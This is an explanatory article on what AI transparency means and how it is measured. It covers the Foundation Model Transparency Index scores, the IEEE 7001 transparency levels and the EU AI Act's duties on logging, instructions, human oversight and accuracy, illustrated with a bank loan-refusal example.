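# Measuring and ensuring the transparency of AI systems: the metrics, and the questions that metrics cannot settle

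## What does it mean for an AI system to be transparent?

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which a given audience can get, understand and use true information about an AI system, its maker or one of its decisions. The ideal is much older than AI. Sweden opened government documents to the public by law in 1766, and *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) traces the idea from there through the free-software movement and the open government of recent decades to today's disputes over algorithms. Citizens wanted to see what officials were doing so they could hold them accountable, and people now want transparency in software for much the same reason. Transparency has become the most common principle in ethical guidelines for AI.

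People demand transparency partly because most AI systems learn from examples. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the outputs fit past cases, so no programmer writes down the rule that separates good borrowers from bad ones. The result is often a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow.

### Four things that can be transparent

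Suppose a bank rejects a nurse's application for an €8,000 loan based on a credit-scoring model it bought from a software company. If she asks for transparency, she could mean any of four things.

If a bank used an AI model to refuse a woman a loan, transparency about the developer would mean telling her who built the model, where the company got its training data, how it tested the product and who profits from it. Transparency about the system as a product would mean telling her that the bank uses AI, what the model is for, how often it makes mistakes and for which groups, and where nobody should rely on it. Transparency about the decision would mean telling her which facts in her file counted against her, such as two missed phone bills, and what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. Transparency about the model's internal workings would mean giving her the weights and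 the arithmetic that turned her file into a score, which would be complete and accurate but useless to her.

In practice, a system can be transparent in one of these senses but not in another. A company can publish all of a model's weights but nothing about its training data. A bank can give the nurse an accurate reason while its supplier keeps the model secret. Whether a system is transparent can't be answered until someone says which of the four senses they mean.

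### Transparent to whom?

Anyone who calls an AI system transparent also has to say to whom. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, and the members of that audience need different information. A loan officer who uses a scoring system needs to know when to distrust the score. A loan applicant doesn't use the system but is affected by its decision, and needs a reason for the decision and a way to challenge it. An auditor needs access to the test data and error rates across thousands of cases, broken down by group. An accident investigator, called in after the system has refused everyone from one town for three weeks, for example, needs records of which version was running, what data went in, what had changed the week before, and whether any employee overrode the system. Information that helps one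 of these people may be of little use to another, so the engineering standard IEEE 7001 sets separate levels of transparency for different audiences.

Current transparency practices appear to serve the people who build AI systems, and policymakers, better than ordinary users. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), 94 people who build such systems or products on top of them, and 56 policymakers. All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy, but only 28% of users thought current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Just 29% of users knew of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its limits, compared with 73% of builders. Needs also depended on the task. The share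 of users who put information about the system's limits among their top three wishes rose from 12% for a low-stakes query to 44% for a question about health.

The survey recorded which features people believed they had, and the groups may have had different products in mind, so it does not show that developers withhold more from users than from builders. Users may just not know where to look, though that would still be a failure of transparency as defined above. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, borrow a distinction from David Heald's work on government: transparency is nominal when an organisation releases information, and effective only when a recipient can understand and use it.

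### Why systems are opaque

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates three sources of opacity, and they call for different cures.

One kind of opacity is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The reasons can be respectable. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) mentions keeping an advantage over competitors, preventing people from gaming a system once they know its rules, and protecting personal data in the training set. It adds that the legal protection of such secrecy can also hide discrimination. The law can remedy this kind of opacity by compelling disclosure or by letting an inspector examine the system in confidence.

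Another source of opacity is lack of technical knowledge. Most people cannot read code, so publishing it does not help them understand the system. Teaching them helps, as does having an expert read the code for them, though Larsson and colleagues worry that calls for "AI literacy" shift the work of scrutinizing AI systems from companies and authorities to individual customers.

Even if the supplier opened its files and the nurse took a degree in computer science, the scale and character of learned models would still make them hard to understand. An old-fashioned credit scorecard adds and subtracts points for a dozen facts, and she could redo the sum by hand. A learned model may pass hundreds of inputs through millions of weights, and no single weight need correspond to anything she would recognise as a reason. Disclosure does not solve this problem, which requires either a simpler model or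 a method for explaining a complicated one.

### Neighbouring words, and no agreed definition

The scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning it is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches an output. (Researchers also use "interpretability" for the study of what goes on inside large models.) Explainability is the capacity to give reasons for an output in terms people can understand, often through a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness if it misdescribes what the model did, even if it is clear.

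Accountability is more distinct from transparency. It requires that somebody answer for the decision and face consequences if it was wrong. Aula and Erkkilä report that some scholars treat transparency as a form of accountability, some treat it as a preliminary step, and some think the relationship depends on what is revealed. The nurse's case is a reason to distinguish the two. She may learn exactly why the bank refused her, but if the reason is lawful and no one at the bank has the power to reopen her file, the knowledge does not help her. She then lacks contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed.

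Official documents do little to distinguish these terms. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven of them, including one law (the European Union's AI Act), the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group and several technical standards. The criteria included whether a document relates transparency to training data or failure modes, and whether it names affected non-users as an audience. At least two researchers rated each document, a larger group discussed disagreements, and anything still unsettled was marked "unclear". Almost all the documents required transparency, but they differed considerably over what information that meant and for whom, and their definitions were often vague. The raters even had to count a definition of "explainability" or "traceability" as a definition of transparency where a document used the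 word in a closely related sense. This was a pilot study, and its documents were hand-picked and largely European.

*Transparency of AI Systems*, by Müller, Lazar and Heck, sets out a definition from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Transparency means providing information on every stage of a system's life, from planning to decommissioning, and on its "ecosystem", which includes the provider, the development process and the supply chain, so that everyone concerned can assess the system against their own needs. The definition is deliberately technology-neutral and open to interpretation so that it will not date, but this means nobody could score a product against it as it stands. It also relies on what the provider discloses, and Müller and colleagues warn of "pseudo-transparency", where a company labels an opaque product transparent in order to sell it. They add that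 disclosure can help attackers, and recommend giving out only as much information as necessary.

Larsson and colleagues instead divide transparency into four facets: explanation (what anyone can work out about the model), mediation (the words, pictures and screens that carry the explanation), literacy (the background knowledge the recipient brings to it) and law (which balances openness against other interests). This division is less quotable than a definition but better for finding faults. The bank may have a sound explanation but present it in a badly written letter. The letter may be clear, but the nurse may lack the background to follow it. Or the supplier's trade secrets may keep the decisive part out of the letter.

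### Turning the idea into a number

Nobody can put a ruler against transparency. Social scientists have long had this trouble with democracy and social class, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, start with a person's height, where each reading is the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height, h. Averaging won't remove the error if the readings come from dating profiles, where men overstate their height more than women do. Something like socioeconomic status has no predefined true value to measure. Someone first has to decide what counts as socioeconomic status, then infer it from things people can observe, such as income and education.

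Translating a general idea into something that can be observed and scored is called operationalisation. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, split this work into stages, which the loan example can illustrate. The background concept is everything people mean by transparent lending. The systematised concept is one explicit version of it, which might be that a refused applicant can find out within a week which facts counted most against her. The instrument is the means of measuring this, perhaps ten indicators (single yes-or-no or graded items that contribute to a score), two trained raters, a sample of the bank's letters and a rule for adding up the scores. The measurement is the result, say seven out of ten. Wallach and colleagues want the stages kept separate because the nurse can argue about the systematised concept, but only if the choice isn't hidden in a scoring rule.

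A score needs to be reliable, which means that measuring the same thing twice gives about the same answer. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher. A statistical model of teaching quality gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching had presumably not changed that much.

It also needs to be valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. This is harder, and a measure can be perfectly reliable without being valid. Some American health systems chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care and therefore had lower costs for the same needs, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, which several kinds of evidence can support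 but never fully prove. A transparency score that counted published pages would fail in much the same way. The bank could post four hundred pages and get full marks from every rater, while the nurse understood no more than before.

The indicators cannot settle whether seven out of ten is enough. Somebody has to set an acceptance threshold, the level at which people agree that a system may be used.

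### Counting errors, and a working test

The same difficulty arises with performance, where numbers are easier to get. Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers, 100 of whom defaulted.

| | Model: refuse | Model: lend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Repaid | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases the model gets right, here 80 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 89%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, here 80 of the 100 defaulters, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly clears, here 810 of the 900 who repaid, or 90%. Accuracy alone can be very misleading. A model that lent to everybody would have an accuracy of 90%, one point higher, but a sensitivity of zero. The 89% also doesn't show that more than half of the people this model would refuse (90 of 170) repaid their loans.

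If the bank tightens its cut-off so that the model catches 90 defaulters but also refuses 180 people who would have repaid, sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 80%. The bank's risk officer likes the change, but a consumer advocate does not. They can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether stopping ten more defaults is worth turning away ninety more sound borrowers. They cannot resolve that disagreement by testing the model further.

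As a working test, if two people agree on every measurement and still disagree about what to do, their remaining disagreement is not about engineering. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar distinction for fairness. Disputes over how to measure one agreed understanding of fairness are about modelling assumptions, while disputes between different understandings are "debates about values". They argue that people should treat these as debates about values, because conducting them in mathematical terms excludes many of the people the outcome affects.

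The test needs care because the risk officer and the advocate might actually disagree about a fact that nobody has checked, such as whether refused applicants turn to worse lenders. In that case, someone should check it. The test also misses value judgments made earlier, when somebody chooses costs as a stand-in for need or decides which ten indicators to count. Two people can agree on a measurement without noticing those judgments.

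### Seeing and knowing

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, object to the ideal of transparency itself. They argue that most calls for transparency assume that observing a system yields insight, which yields the knowledge needed to govern it. They list ten ways this reasoning fails. For example, disclosure puts pressure only on those who can be shamed, and companies that trade in personal data have proved fairly immune. It also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information. An organisation can release so much that the important part is hard to spot. A system that keeps learning will have changed by the time anyone reads what was disclosed.

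People may not understand a system even when they have complete access to it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could see the entire design but, according to Ananny and Crawford, could not say exactly where the fault was.

Ananny and Crawford allow that access to code may be necessary, but claim that it is never sufficient. Much of their critique concerns validity. A score that counts disclosures measures what people could see, and finding out whether they understand any more as a result requires testing them. The complaint about power is different, because a better measure would not make an indifferent company care. Ananny and Crawford would rather look across a system, at the people, institutions and data around the model, than inside it. They give no procedure for doing this, and it would be hard to write indicators for. They do offer questions to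 ask about any proposed disclosure, including what good comes of seeing what it reveals and what remains out of sight.

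## How is the openness of AI developers scored?

The best-known score for the openness of AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team based at Stanford University launched in October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that other companies can build products on. The index gives each developer up to 100 points for what it tells the public about its main model and its practices. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies, which averaged 41 points. IBM got 95, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney got 14 each.

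### How the index works

The team first chooses 100 yes-or-no indicators, drawing on research about transparency, and has outside researchers and an advisory board review them. It groups them by stage of a model's development and use. In 2025, 34 "upstream" indicators covered what goes into a model, such as training data, the people who label it, computing power, energy and money. Another 30 covered the model itself, including its design, its abilities, the risks its developer tested for and how the developer released it. The last 36, called "downstream", covered who uses the model and for what, which uses the developer forbids, and how the developer handles incidents.

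The team then asked 23 companies for a report on their flagship models. Seven agreed. The team wrote reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), using what the companies had published. The rest, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, got no score. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

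For the six reports it wrote, the team also used an AI agent to search the companies' official websites. On average, the agent found material that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found on eight. People checked the agent's findings and did all the scoring. Researchers searched without an agent for the 2023 edition, so they probably gave some zeros for information that companies had disclosed but the researchers hadn't found.

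Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 89% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. If they had awarded the same number of points at random, they would have agreed a little over half the time. Each company then had a week to respond, and many followed up with long email exchanges and calls. The average score rose by almost ten points at this stage, and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose by 19.

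### One indicator up close

Indicator 24 concerns the chips on which a developer trained its model. To earn the point, the developer has to give both the type and the number of chips, the number to at least one significant figure. It gets nothing for naming the chips it generally uses without linking them to this model. It doesn't have to describe how the chips were connected. IBM got the point for disclosing that it had used 768 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs the index. OpenAI disclosed nothing and got zero, according to CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

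Yes-or-no scoring can miss differences in how informative companies' answers are. Meta reported 7.38 million hours of H100 chip time for its Llama 4 models but not how many chips it used, so it received no credit under these rules, even though an outsider can learn more about the scale of the training from the hours than from the number of chips. AI21 Labs gave exact counts of two kinds of chip in 2024 and only "about 1,500 processors" in 2025, but its score on the indicator did not change.

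### What the scores show

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Average of these nine | – | 55 | 49 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

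Companies were most secretive about their training data. On average they earned 15% of the points for describing its size, languages and subject matter and giving outsiders access to it. Eight of the 13 earned none. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power. They did much better on policies for acceptable use (69%) and on safeguards for businesses that build on their models (75%). Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed what their models had cost to build. IBM reported $10 million.

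Twelve of the 13 companies published scores from tests of what their models could do, but none disclosed how much of the test material was also in the training data. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model solved the problems or had been trained on them. Only four companies published the results of risk tests when they released their models.

### How much of the fall is a change in conduct?

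Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the 2025 results, which only partly support its title. The average score fell by 17 points, partly because the set of companies changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points, while the five companies that left the index after 2024 had averaged about 63. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only six points. That figure somewhat understates the decline, because big gains by IBM and Writer offset much of the others' losses. Seven of the nine lost points, and the median fell from 55 to 41.

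The indicators also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 55 were new and the other 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. Some became harder to satisfy. Previously, a company could earn a point for a description of its model's abilities as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Others became easier. For example, a company now has to name only its five largest sources of data instead of all of them. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores.

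Some companies, including several large developers, did become more secretive, but the 17 points don't measure by how much. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 and named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data, although the requirement had changed little from the version in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024). Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

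The previous year's rise also needs careful interpretation. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 index. But in 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published, while in 2024 they let companies submit new information. Each company did this for about 17 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. That information did become public, but only because the researchers asked for it.

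### What a point is worth

A company's score is a plain sum:

S = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀

where each x is 1 if the company earned the point and 0 if it didn't. Publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone run and study it, therefore counts for as much as publishing an organisation chart. The number of indicators on each topic works as a hidden weight. In 2025 there were nine on computing power and five on risks.

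This can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Google beat Amazon by two points, earning ten that Amazon missed and missing eight that Amazon earned. Giving those eight somewhat more weight would reverse the order. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is much more secure. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI missed, while OpenAI earned only two that Anthropic missed, for rewarding people who report flaws and for its policy on deleting users' data. OpenAI would rank higher only if those two points counted for more than the other 13 combined.

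Equal weights aren't neutral, though they look it. A climate campaigner and a safety researcher could accept all 1,300 judgments and still rank the companies differently if they weighted the indicators by their own priorities.

### Candour, truth and usefulness

The index measures how open companies are about their practices, not whether those practices are good, so IBM's score of 95 out of 100 is not a judgment of its conduct. A developer can earn the point on pay and protection for the workers who produce its data by stating that it doesn't know what these are. IBM earned a point for describing its outside testing, including its ability to look at its results on public leaderboards and then choose not to publish them. One argument for scoring this way is that an admission of ignorance is true information, and penalizing it would encourage companies to keep quiet.

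The score can even mislead about openness. One indicator covers whether a company has measured how well its safety training works by testing the model before and after. IBM replied that it does not test the model beforehand because a model at that stage isn't suited to the tests, and the scorers accepted the explanation and gave it the point. In their summary of the results, Wan and colleagues then list IBM as one of three companies that disclose evaluations of how well such measures work, although IBM had only given a reasonable explanation for having no result.

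Nor does a point mean that the information is correct. In one answer IBM gives a score of 8.15 on AttaQ, a safety test. In another it gives AttaQ scores between 0.81 and 0.87, and it adds elsewhere that it holds back any model that averages below 0.8. The 8.15 is presumably a slip, but IBM got the point for that answer as well. Detailed figures do at least give outsiders something to check. IBM reports that it trained one model with 832,102 hours of chip time, at 0.7 kilowatts per chip, with 30% added for cooling and other overheads:

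832,102 × 0.7 × 1.3 ≈ 757,000 kilowatt-hours

That matches the energy use it reports. Whether the 832,102 hours is right is something only IBM can confirm.

### Working for the score

A measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, which economists call Goodhart's law. Companies that care about their transparency score have a reason to work on the score rather than on transparency itself. The index is open to this problem in some obvious ways. Every company earned points for publishing its terms of use and a log of changes to its model, which it would want to publish anyway. In 2025 the team gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the samples.

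That might be gaming, or it might just be a company doing as it was asked. Answers in a common format are also easier to compare. Wan and colleagues say they want the index to change companies' behaviour as well as measure it, and it has had some success. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their models' weights from theft, despite promising the White House that they would protect them. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described their protections, and some did so for the first time because of the index.

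The usual way to discourage answers that reveal little is to make the questions stricter, as the team did in 2025. But this makes it harder to compare one year with the next, and showing change over time is one of the main reasons to have an index. The team could ease the problem by also scoring each company on a fixed core of old indicators, but the nine unchanged indicators are too few to serve as that core.

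The Stanford centre also has partnerships with Google and IBM. The researchers disclose these partnerships and say they had no influence on the scores. Anyone who suspects that the scorers were generous to IBM can read the company's answers in the published reports.

### Other ways of looking

Developers also publish model cards, short documents that set out a model's intended uses, test results and limits. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The index shows nearly the opposite pattern for training, probably because people who give a model away have less reason to hide how they made it. They seem no more willing than large companies to describe its flaws. Liang and colleagues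 also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models rose somewhat afterwards. This suggests that people notice documentation, but downloads don't measure how well they understand the model.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looks at what happens after release. The non-profit, whose partners include AI companies, reviewed more than 150 documents covering 13 organisations. The report gives verbal grades instead of points to "practice leaders" and to the rest of the field for four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents, and sharing users' feedback. The leaders made "significant" progress on usage information and "moderate" progress on the other three. The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect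 jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

Verbal grades avoid the false precision of a score like 41, but they can be inconsistent. The report's summary grades the rest of the field's progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. Partnership on AI also notes that companies increasingly share information privately with governments and with one another. A developer that told a regulator everything and the public nothing would score very badly in the index. That is fair if the public is the audience, but the score would make the company look less accountable than it is.

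### What raises a score

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Companies that take part may be more open to begin with, so Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators where writing a report doesn't raise a company's score, because they cover things that are either public or don't exist, such as published weights or terms of use. The gap there was much smaller, 4.6 points against 3.5. Six indicators aren't many, but the result suggests that a good part of the overall difference comes from writing a report and the rest from being more open.

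Developers that sell mainly to other businesses also seem to be more open. The four that do averaged 68 points, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer trained and tested it. All four also wrote their own reports, but that alone doesn't seem to explain their scores, because Google, Meta and OpenAI did the same and averaged only 36. Amazon, however, is one of the four and scored 39, so the group's high average comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

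These three companies' models are also not the ones most people use. Developers disclose the least about training compute for the models that probably used the most. The five large American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all scored between 31 and 46. The researchers guess that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but gain little by reaching the top.

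There is still little evidence on the effect of legal pressure. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, fully or in part, scored 11 points more than the others, but without IBM the gap would be four points. The code also came out midway through the scoring, too late to have had much effect. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the team has matched its indicators to the official template, so scores on that topic should rise.

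### Starting from the reader

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) would instead begin with the person who reads the disclosure and the decision that person has to make. Investors need to know about threats to a company's finances, governments about effects on society, and safety researchers about the model. Results on technical tests may help a researcher but are unlikely to mean much to an investor. They think a company should therefore identify its readers and publish what could change their decisions, on a regular schedule and in a form that allows comparison. They also discuss draft recommendations on disclosure from Partnership on AI, which employs Wallace and is one of Allison-Hope's consulting clients.

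They are right that the index can't show whether any one audience has enough information, because it adds up information meant for a dozen different audiences. But their argument leaves open who gets to choose the audience. If companies choose, they may well write for investors, who can reward them, and neglect the workers who label their data. A fixed list of 100 questions at least ensures that companies are still asked the awkward ones. The two approaches could be combined by grouping the same indicators by audience and giving each company a separate score for each group.

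A much shorter list might also help. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) argues that companies could begin with one number, the computing power used to train each model, because they already know it and could publish it immediately. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer published this figure. Google told the index team that it keeps the figure private because competitors or attackers could combine it with other details to work out its methods.

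None of this shows whether a higher score leaves outsiders better informed. Wan and colleagues measured what companies released and did not test any readers. To find out, someone would have to give a company's report to, for example, a hospital manager considering buying its model, and check whether she could then answer questions about the model's limits that she couldn't answer before. In practice, she would also have to know that the report exists. Most of the ordinary users in Smith and colleagues' survey did not know about system cards, so a developer could raise its score from 35 to 95 without most of its users noticing.

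## What do standards and laws require, and can compliance be tested?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores whatever companies choose to publish. Standards and laws can instead specify what the maker or user of an AI system must provide, and to whom. An inspector can check compliance with some of these duties by looking for a log or a label. Other duties depend on how people interpret words like "sufficient" and "meaningful".

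### Transparency in levels

IEEE, an international association of engineers, approved a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems in December 2021. IEEE 7001-2021 is free to download, and IEEE (2022) says it sets out "measurable, testable levels of transparency". It applies to any system that makes decisions itself, including loan software. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain how they and others drafted the standard, and define transparency as passing on honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour in a form meaningful to the recipient.

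The standard has a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. An assessor only has to decide whether the feature that a level requires is there or not. In the draft, the levels for robots looked roughly like this for two of the groups:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
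|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different situations | A device that records what happened around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation | A dated and timed log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action on request | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's main decisions added |
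| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Unlike the levels for investigators, the levels for users don't build on one another. A designer can provide the simulation without the manual, so a higher level for users doesn't always mean more transparency.

The investigator from the earlier example has to find out why a bank's system refused everyone from one town for three weeks. With a level 2 log, she could see what data went in, what employees did and what scores came out. She would need level 4 to see the system's reasons. For a learned model with millions of weights, it may not be possible to write those reasons down in a form she could use.

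Winfield and colleagues deliberately set some levels beyond what robots could do in 2021, including those that require a robot to answer users' questions. A robot with a language model can now answer such questions fluently, but its answers may be false. False answers would fail the standard's definition of transparency, which requires honesty, but the levels, at least as the draft describes them, include no method for detecting them.

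### A toy bear and a vacuum cleaner

Engineers can use the standard to assess an existing system or to specify what a new one will need. Winfield and colleagues work through an invented example of each. In the first, they assess RoboTED, an existing talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an internet connection. In the second, a company called nextVac wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals and care homes, and it specifies the transparency levels before designing the product.

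| Group | Level RoboTED reaches | Evidence for RoboTED | Level nextVac requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents and an interactive online guide | 1 and 2 |
| Wider public | 1 | The bear announces on waking that it is a robot | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy-safety certificate, and documents on how the makers validated the bear | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log | 3 |
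| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An assessment of the bear's ethical risks | 4 |

The bear gets level 2 for accident investigators only because Winfield and colleagues assume that its makers have followed earlier advice to add a data log. Without one, an investigation would have been almost impossible. The specification for the vacuum cleaner also has to include a justification for what it leaves out. It doesn't require a log of the reasons for the robot's actions, because the robot has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn. Including the justification is useful because a later reader can challenge it if the company adds a learning component.

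The bear example also exposes a weakness in the assessment, which doesn't test whether users understand what they are told. Winfield and colleagues identify a risk that a child will come to believe that the bear cares about her. The bear earns its level for the public by announcing that it is a robot, and its manual warns parents about the risk. The assessor can confirm that the announcement exists, but finding out whether a four-year-old understands it would take a study with children.

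A product complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with only a decent manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues say it would be misleading to call a product "compliant" without giving its level for every group. They leave the choice of level to an assessment of the harm the system could do. Testers can therefore use the standard to check whether a product has a given feature, but someone still has to judge whether its features are enough.

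Its general wording also leaves many choices to designers. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment in which researchers used the standard to design a more transparent service robot, having it give people more information and adding gestures and signs around the room. Another team could have followed the same standard and built something quite different.

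ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard from 2025, is a taxonomy that defines the kinds of information different audiences may need about an AI system. It can help a supplier and a customer use the same terms, but it has no levels of transparency, so they can't use it to judge how transparent the system is.

### The AI Act and its new dates

Unlike these voluntary standards, the European Union's AI Act is binding, and its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include sorting job applications and, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, credit scoring that can deny people a loan. Other systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Under the Act, the software company in the nurse's case is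 the provider, because it puts the system on the market, and the bank is the deployer, because it uses the system.

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products. According to its preamble, the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The wording of the duties on logging, information, oversight and accuracy did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Her main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not fix.

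Many systems will have much longer to comply than the new dates suggest. If a provider puts a scoring model on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to it until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies in the meantime. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but the nurse's bank could keep using an old model indefinitely.

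### Logs, instructions, oversight and accuracy

Under *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, the log must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result. An inspector can check for each of these items. For every other high-risk system, the log must cover events "relevant" to spotting risks and monitoring the system, and someone has to decide which events those are.

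Article 12 doesn't require a record of the system's reasons, so a log could satisfy it and still fall short of level 4 in the IEEE draft. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* contains a different criticism, that logs of inputs, outputs and errors aren't enough when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from people not really exercising oversight. A bank's log might show that an employee confirmed 300 refusals in an afternoon, but not whether she opened any of the files.

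Providers must also supply instructions. *Article 13* of the amended Act requires these to state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, known risks, the measures for human oversight, and the maintenance the system needs. This list is close to an index with indicators, and two inspectors would probably agree on most of it. But four of the seven items on the system's abilities and limits apply only "when appropriate" or "where applicable". One of the four is how well the system performs for particular groups of people, which an auditor looking for discrimination would want to know.

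Article 13 also requires the system itself to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The deployer here is the bank, so the nurse would never see the instructions, even if they were excellent.

Article 14 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original Act, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. An inspector can check for a stop button and the names of the two people, but would have to test the overseers to find out whether they understand the system's limits. Deployers must choose competent people for the job, but under the 2026 amendment, their separate duty to support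 staff's knowledge of AI doesn't require them to guarantee any specific level of it.

*Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and obliges the provider to declare it. The declaration is easy to check but may not reveal much. The provider of the loan model described earlier could declare only its accuracy of 89%, which was misleading on its own. The article doesn't name sensitivity or specificity, but the nurse's lawyer could argue that they are among the "relevant" measures of accuracy the provider has to declare.

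The Act sets no minimum accuracy for any system. *Recital 74*, in its preamble, links the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The state-of-the-art standard compares a system with what the technology can do, whereas Britain's law on self-driving vehicles compares them with careful and competent human drivers. If the best available systems are poor, a poor system could match the state of the art. The Act might still rule that system out because of its purpose, but it gives no method for deciding.

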